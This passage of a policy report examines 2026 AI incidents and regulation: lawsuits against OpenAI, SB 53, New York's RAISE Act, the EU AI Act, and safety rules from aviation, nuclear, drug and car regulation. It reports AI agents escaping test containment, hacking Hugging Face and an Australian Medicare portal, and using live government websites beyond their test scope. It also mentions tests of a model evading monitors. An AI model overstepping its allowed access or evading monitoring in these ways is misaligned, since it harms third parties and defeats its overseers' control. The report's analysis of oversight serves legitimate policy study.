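OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers hacking, but OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models it graded "critical", and it gave no model that grade until Astra in September. The published rule therefore allowed the company to test a dangerous research model without monitoring it.

California's SB 53 did not help either. According to KQED, developers must report a safety incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. State officials said the hack fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED in July that it was still a strong law. By September, he was saying that Governor Gavin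 Newsom should have signed the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In August, OpenAI itself had asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that it may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

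The American public learned what had happened because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish it. KQED noted in July that they were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. The other developers may have had no such incidents or may not have disclosed them, and nothing then in force in the United States would have revealed which was true.

### OpenAI rewrites its framework

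On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. It said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. Constantin reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

OpenAI put some new rules into practice before it had rewritten the text. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it would have been useful in early July, and the company is now setting them.

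The 30-minute rule partly answers the complaint that harm thresholds are too high. The model's behaviour triggers the rule regardless of the damage that follows, so OpenAI did not have to decide how many deaths make an incident severe. The rule applies to a break-in at one small company as well as to an attack on a power grid.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation, an "aspirational north star", and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

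These changes are substantial and respond directly to what went wrong. But most of them concern containing and monitoring models, which would do little to help someone whose delusion a chatbot is encouraging. OpenAI also wrote the new rules itself and can still amend them.

### California's lawsuit

SB 53 did not require a report, but California had other laws it could use. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company on November 16, about four months after the intrusion.

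The suit relies on two general laws that were not written for AI. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other lets the state ask a court to end a public nuisance, an activity that endangers the public. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

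The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that voluntary disclosure leaves the public unaware of some incidents.

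An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the incident and to the stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic's own reports show that other developers have this problem, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it ran its tests. A court has yet to decide that allegation.

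The suit gives some support to the argument that public promises carry legal risk, since the state treats OpenAI's safety assurances as part of the alleged wrongdoing. But it could also discourage companies from making such promises, because lawyers will advise a company to say less if it can be sued for falling short of what it said.

### Breaches of government websites

A similar intrusion preceded the one at Hugging Face. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". California's complaint lists foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the systems that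 OpenAI's agents reached, apparently referring to this breach.

The delay is more worrying than the damage. If OpenAI had noticed and understood the breach in June, it would have had a clear warning before its models reached Hugging Face. And for about three months, the people responsible for protecting the portal could not look for the weakness or check what the agent had seen.

Anthropic published a similar report about its own models on October 9. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Fortune reports that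 in July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, but objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its framework did not require the suspension, because a bogus visa application falls far short of a catastrophic risk. To its credit, the company itself reported the visa applications to the government, but it had let its models reach live government websites for months before taking a fairly obvious precaution.

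The federal government responded faster than it did to the Hugging Face incident. The White House's new AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Within days, it put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a way for companies to do so, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents. Hoefer thinks this may matter more than the visa applications did. The White House's demand, unlike SB 53, did not depend on deaths or injuries.

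### Deaths and violence linked to chatbots

The worst harms in these cases happened to chatbot users. The first well-known suits were against Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its characters, and his mother sued that October. Other families also sued. In November 2025, the company stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the families' suits.

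Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes one official response that did come before a possible harm. The company has since said its buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, although adults' data will transfer with the service.

OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT caused his suicide. They are suing OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn, among other claims, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* coverage. They filed the suit in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

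The plaintiffs in another suit argue that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence, because its design imitates clinical empathy and draws out users' feelings. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) calls the legal theories in these cases untested. Courts will also have to decide how much a chatbot contributed to each death. So the claim that existing law covers these harms is partly a prediction about how courts will rule.

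Company policy sometimes seems to have failed even when a person used it as intended. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports on a woman who says the chatbot fed her stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. She had sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. According to her complaint, the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the man's account. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is right, OpenAI received a specific warning through its reporting channel but had no rule or person to make it act.

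Boone reports that by November 2026 at least eight states were also suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The Florida Attorney General calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and wants to hold Altman personally liable, which would be harder for an executive to dismiss as a cost of doing business. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. On October 30 it announced further protections for teenagers, which its *Safety* page lists with a report on community safety.

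None of OpenAI's capability thresholds covers these harms. The nearest category was persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in the month Adam Raine died. The timing was a coincidence, and the category probably would not have helped him, since it dealt with changing people's beliefs on a large scale. But OpenAI narrowed its framework shortly before the evidence of harm from chatbot conversations grew.

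### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

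xAI's framework had no rule about such images, but its acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. The policy covered the harm, but the product allowed it. American law also had a gap at the time. A 2025 federal statute made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but platforms did not have to remove such images within 48 hours until May 2026.

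Governments moved quickly once the images had spread. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation, as did California's attorney general. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Regulators deserve much of the credit for this correction, which was the fastest of the six, but it could not retrieve the pictures of women that had already circulated.

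### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023. In September 2025 it ordered several companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, to hand over information about their chatbots. It began another investigation in the summer of 2026, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later in October that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

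The commission is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, which requires no minimum number of deaths. It can also compel companies to hand over internal records, which the researchers who audited the frameworks could not do. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The commission has not yet announced any findings.

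### Whether wider frameworks would have prevented the harm

A wider framework would probably have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion if it had required monitoring whenever a capable model could use tools, including in tests. OpenAI's estimate that its monitors would have raised the alarm in time warrants some caution, because it concerns a system that the company improved after the incident. The requirement would also have needed to apply regardless of the model's grade. OpenAI had underestimated this model, so a rule that depended on the company's own assessment could have failed for the same reason.

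The same kind of rule would have suited the case of the government websites. Anthropic's remedy was to cut off live internet access, which didn't involve judging catastrophic risk or testing what the model could do. The false police tip came from one of Anthropic's smaller models, which a framework built around the most capable models could easily have overlooked.

Preventing the deaths is harder, and nobody can know whether a better-behaved chatbot would have saved a particular person. But some of the later safeguards needed no scientific advance, and parental controls are an old idea. A framework that made release depend on how a model treats users in a crisis could have forced OpenAI to consider these safeguards before launch. OpenAI can evidently measure such things, since in October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations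 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. There is no sign that this work detracted from its tests for biological weapons, though OpenAI has not published enough to rule that out.

Broadening the leading developers' frameworks would have made no difference to Character.AI, because the company had no such framework. Only a law covering all chatbot services, or a condition imposed by the supplier of its underlying model, could have applied to it.

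Widening xAI's framework might not have helped either. The company already had a written rule against the images, and a week after publishing its limit on lying, it had released a coding model that exceeded that limit. X was able to restrict Grok within about three weeks, so the technical means were available, but the company had no reason to use them until governments started blocking the product.

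## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

No American law required xAI to follow its own framework when it released a model in August 2025 that exceeded the company's limit on lying. California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their frameworks since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has a similar effect through a code of practice that companies can sign. All three laws let companies write their own frameworks but give governments the power to penalise companies that don't follow them.

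| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | The same | No number; large-scale risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| What developers publish | The framework, reasons for material changes, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to limit the risk |
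| What they report to government | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | A report on each model before release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

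### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If xAI had put its limit on lying in such a framework and exceeded it in 2026 with a model of that size, the attorney general could have sued, and a court rather than xAI would have decided whether the limit applied to a coding model.

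The law is much less demanding about what a framework contains. A developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. But it doesn't have to adopt any particular threshold or promise to withhold a model, so a framework that leaves most decisions to executives can satisfy the law. A developer can also loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have required Google DeepMind and xAI to explain why they weakened commitments in 2025, but it would not have prevented the changes.

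The harm threshold is far lower than the "thousands" of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. However, SB 53 counts an incident only if it comes about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
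- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore excludes some disasters above the threshold. If a criminal closely directed a model through an attack on several hospitals and 60 patients died, the attack would probably not count, because a human was overseeing the model. Suicides after conversations with a chatbot don't count either, because they happen one at a time.

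A much smaller harm can trigger the duty to report. A developer that loses control of a model must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if one person is injured. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. But an intrusion that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, will usually go unreported. An early version of the bill set the harm threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators later lowered that number, but another Assembly analysis shows that they also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm.

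The public will not see the incident reports, but National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) says the state will publish anonymised annual summaries of them, starting by January 1, 2027. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers, but not to the harm threshold.

New York copied most of California's law. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter than California's law in a few places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. A new office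 in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further reporting rules. It could perhaps use that power to ask about incidents that hurt nobody, which California would probably need new legislation to do.

### How Europe treats harm to fundamental rights

The AI Act covers "systemic" risks, which include large-scale effects on fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Neither American law covers harm to these rights.

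The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers should assess and limit these risks. The European Commission (2025) says developers can rely on this part of the code to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused when the code appeared, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

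In March 2025, while experts were still drafting the code, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) published a joint letter from civil society groups. The groups objected that the latest draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis", in a list of risks that companies might consider. The final code is stricter. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, signatories must use a list that includes risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. They are expected to do this before each major decision, such as a release or a large training run.

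But the code requires signatories to treat only four risks as systemic in every case: CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory can consider discrimination, decide for itself that the risk isn't systemic, and do no more about it under the code. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as its public summary under the code, covers only the four required risks.

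Europe is stricter about incidents. A single death that a model directly or indirectly causes is a serious incident, and so is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to the law firm BCLP. They have 10 days to report a death. If a chatbot contributed to one teenager's suicide, the developer might have to report it in Europe, but that death would not meet either American state's definition of an incident. Such a report could alert a regulator to a pattern.

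Europe has had little time to enforce these rules. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office would be able to enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones.

### What a violation costs

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. The company therefore took in about $128,000 a minute, which would cover SB 53's maximum penalty in just under eight minutes and New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation in about 23 minutes.

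Comparing the maximum penalty with the cost of complying is more useful. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If delaying a model by one week cost the company 1% of a week's revenue, it would lose $13 million, or 13 times the maximum penalty, so a developer that weighed only the fine against that loss would release the model.

Europe's fines are large enough to change that calculation. A company with annual revenue of $68 billion could be fined up to about $2 billion. The Commission can also ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine developers that refuse.

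A violation in California can cost a company more than the fine. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI causes, but Kumayama, Levi and colleagues warn in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the state's False Advertising Law may apply to a published framework. Courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation under such consumer laws, so total penalties could far exceed $1 million. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records.

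*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does make whistleblowing safer for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation to the attorney general. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

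### The incentive to promise less

A company can reduce all these risks by promising less in the document the law requires it to follow. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and says that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. On this account, the law did not bind Anthropic to its more detailed promises.

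Anthropic explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to set out what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. OpenAI gives much the same reason for keeping its Preparedness Framework separate from its legal document. The argument is fair, because penalizing every extra promise would expose a careful company to more legal risk than a careless one. Anthropic's compliance document also covers hacking, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold.

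Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires, but this made little difference to its most important change. The company withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. If the promise had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could still have withdrawn it by publishing the new text and its reasons, which it did anyway. The separation matters more for smaller lapses, such as the late and incomplete tests Anthropic admitted to in 2024 under its voluntary policy. Similar lapses under the legal framework could now lead to a penalty.

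SB 53 also covers voluntary policies to some extent. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the framework the law requires. If a voluntary policy described safeguards that the developer knew it did not have, the attorney general could probably sue.

A fine of $1 million seems too small to explain why Anthropic wrote a thin document. Anthropic may have worried more about lawsuits and investigations, or it may have written only what the statute asked for. But raising the fine alone would probably encourage companies to promise even less. Gallagher argues that audits wouldn't solve the problem either, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a document designed to be easy to comply with. Legislators could instead require some of the content, such as which test results would lead a developer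 to withhold a model.

### The complaint about Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow even its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and alleged at least three violations of California's SB 53 that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework describes three tiers of risk for hacking, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but OpenAI assigned no tiers when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It instead graded these models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says contains no assessment of loss of control.

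OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It has a reasonable defence on hacking, because it graded Astra as "critical" and defines that grade almost identically to the top tier in the legal document. The wording of that document also helps OpenAI, because the company says there that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

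The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to defend. OpenAI says in the same document that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk, and SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. OpenAI published tests of whether Astra could evade its monitors, and it could argue that these amounted to the assessment. But a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests belongs in at least the second tier, and OpenAI did not say whether Astra had reached that tier.

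SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court found one violation for each of the four risk categories in each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $12 million.

### Enforcement and OpenAI's proposed changes

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The Midas Project alleged a violation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). When the attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident, the first page of the complaint did not cite SB 53.

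California may still bring a case under SB 53, which had been in force for only 11 months. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the attorney general's office said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. So far, though, older laws that don't depend on a company's framework have been more useful to the state.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to change SB 53, a law it had once opposed. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

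An incident could meet this definition without injuring anyone. It would cover the intrusions at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, but not a chatbot's effect on its own users or the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI is therefore asking for a much lower harm threshold, but only for one kind of harm.

The proposal could also help OpenAI commercially. Fortune (2026) notes that the safeguards are expensive and considers how requiring them would affect competitors. OpenAI has already built many of them, so a new rule would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has not. Smaller companies would be exempt if the rule, like SB 53's framework duty, applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Legislators would also have to decide how good the monitoring must be. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*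 (Johnson, 2026) reports METR telling Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

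Outsiders will find these promises easier to check than the broad ones companies made to the White House in 2023, because whether a company has an auditor on December 31 is a yes-or-no question. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Until the standards are issued, an auditor will have to choose its own criteria or judge a company against the company's own rules.

The Accord sets no fine for missing a deadline. Companies may still take it more seriously than SB 53, because the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, which cost far more than $1 million. But the government is equally free to overlook a broken promise, and the public has no obvious way to make it act.

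The White House also recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards to replace them. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January may well reject the plan. If Congress adopted it, developers would no longer be legally required in California and New York to follow their own frameworks, and the Accord would only add more voluntary promises.

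## How regulated industries limit harm below the level of disaster

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the laws in California and New York focus on mass casualties and enormous economic damage. Regulators of aircraft, factories, medicines and cars worry about disasters too, but they also impose duties on companies for failures that might hurt only one person or nobody. These duties get stricter as the possible harm gets worse.

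### Aviation's ladder of severity

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States. Its guidance on the systems of large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts possible failures into five classes.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
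| Minor | Some physical discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

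Each step in severity from minor to catastrophic makes the permitted probability of a failure 100 times smaller. A failure that killed a single passenger could count as hazardous, so the manufacturer would have to show that it was extremely unlikely. The less severe categories add little work, because manufacturers don't have to calculate anything for minor failures if they build aircraft to ordinary industry practice, which already meets that standard.

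The figure of one in a billion comes from rough assumptions that British regulators made in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faulty systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that rate equally among them. The FAA still uses the result because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

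One broken part must not normally be able to bring down an aircraft, however small the calculated probability of that failure, so designers add backups. A manufacturer also can't rely on a good calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### British and American limits on risk

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out limits on the risk to each person. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986, and its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces their history.

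| Regulator | Risk | Level |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a worker | Intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | Intolerable above about 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE | Death of either | Broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million a year |
| HSE | One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
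| NRC | Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within a mile | No more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| NRC | Death from cancer caused by a plant, for people within 10 miles | No more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes |
| NRC | A large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in a million per year of operation |

HSE's criterion for 50 deaths resembles SB 53's threshold, but it includes a probability. Later HSE guidance extended it to accidents of other sizes by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Under this rule, an accident killing 10 or more people becomes intolerable at a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, and one killing 500 or more at 1 in 50,000.

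HSE based the criterion on a public decision about industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk from the plants just tolerable after improvements and discussion in Parliament. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues found that almost all AI developers scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

#### The duty to go below the limit

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999–2000. But even when they are under the limit, British employers have to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, a principle known as ALARP.

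For sites with major chemical hazards, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, reduced this to two questions for the operator: what more could it do, and why hadn't it done it? The operator had to adopt a sensible measure unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and the guidance mentioned a suggestion that operators close to the upper limit might have to spend up to 10 times the benefit. At that ratio, an operator could have to spend about £16.5 million on a measure expected to save one life.

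The principles of the 2001 framework still apply. In June 2025 HSE said it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change the principles. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, also treats tolerability of risk as central to its decisions.

HSE can act on a risk that is very low on average. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering tenants, many of them young. The imaginary chatbot that contributed to one death per million users a year would be at HSE's lower boundary. If most of those who died were teenagers and the missing safeguard was cheap, HSE's approach would support requiring it.

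#### How much worse a disaster is than many single deaths

In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed a way to give disasters extra weight without ignoring smaller accidents. They suggested raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 100 people would then count as about 251 deaths, or two and a half times as much as 100 accidents that killed one person each. The NRC left this weighting out of its final goals, and HSE's chemical guidance mentions research that questioned the idea. Still, the proposal suggests that people who consider a disaster worse than the sum of its deaths can specify how much worse.

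The American goals are set out in a policy statement, which NRC staff noted in 2000 "was not a regulation", though it influenced how the agency wrote its rules. In 1990 the commission had concluded that calculations of accident risk were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and it used the goals mainly to judge whether its own regulations were strict enough.

The NRC now wants to drop the rule that radiation doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable, the American counterpart of ALARP. In July, McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the dose limits would stay the same, with stricter measures as a worker's dose approached the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity. However, doses could creep up towards the limits. The case also shows that governments,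 too, loosen safety rules under pressure. The administration wants far more nuclear power, partly to supply AI data centres.

### Medicines and cars

Since 1962, American law has required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. But trials rarely include more than a few thousand people, so they miss rare reactions. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level.

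Companies therefore have to keep reporting after approval. A company must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include deaths, hospital stays and lasting disability, and a reaction is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it. The company must report the reaction even if it doubts the drug was responsible. A single report seldom proves much, but the FDA can look for patterns across many reports.

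The FDA can also act before it has counted any deaths. In 2004 it required its strongest warning on antidepressants after pooling 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide, but about 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo.

In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards and need no government approval before selling them. But a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days and repair the cars free of charge, even if no one has been hurt. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could let them roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, which it disabled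 with a software update.

Under this rule, the five days begin only when the company decides that it has found a defect, a weakness that critics of AI frameworks would recognise. General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, about a decade after some of its engineers learned of the fault. A compensation fund later linked the switches to 124 deaths. Large manufacturers must also send NHTSA quarterly reports of claims that a defect killed or injured someone, so the agency can investigate before the company admits a defect.

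### One death under four sets of rules

Suppose one person dies and the family blames a product. The table shows how American rules for drugs, cars and airliners would treat the case, and then how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would.

| Product | What the company must do | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription drug | Report the death within 15 days if the label doesn't list the reaction, and investigate it | The FDA can seek a new warning, restrict the drug or withdraw its approval |
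| Car | Include the claim in its next quarterly report, and recall the cars if it finds a safety defect | NHTSA can investigate and order a recall |
| Airliner | The airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents | The FAA can order inspections or repairs of every aircraft with the same fault |
| Chatbot, under OpenAI's framework | Nothing, unless the death points to one of the risks the framework tracks | OpenAI can decide to change the product |

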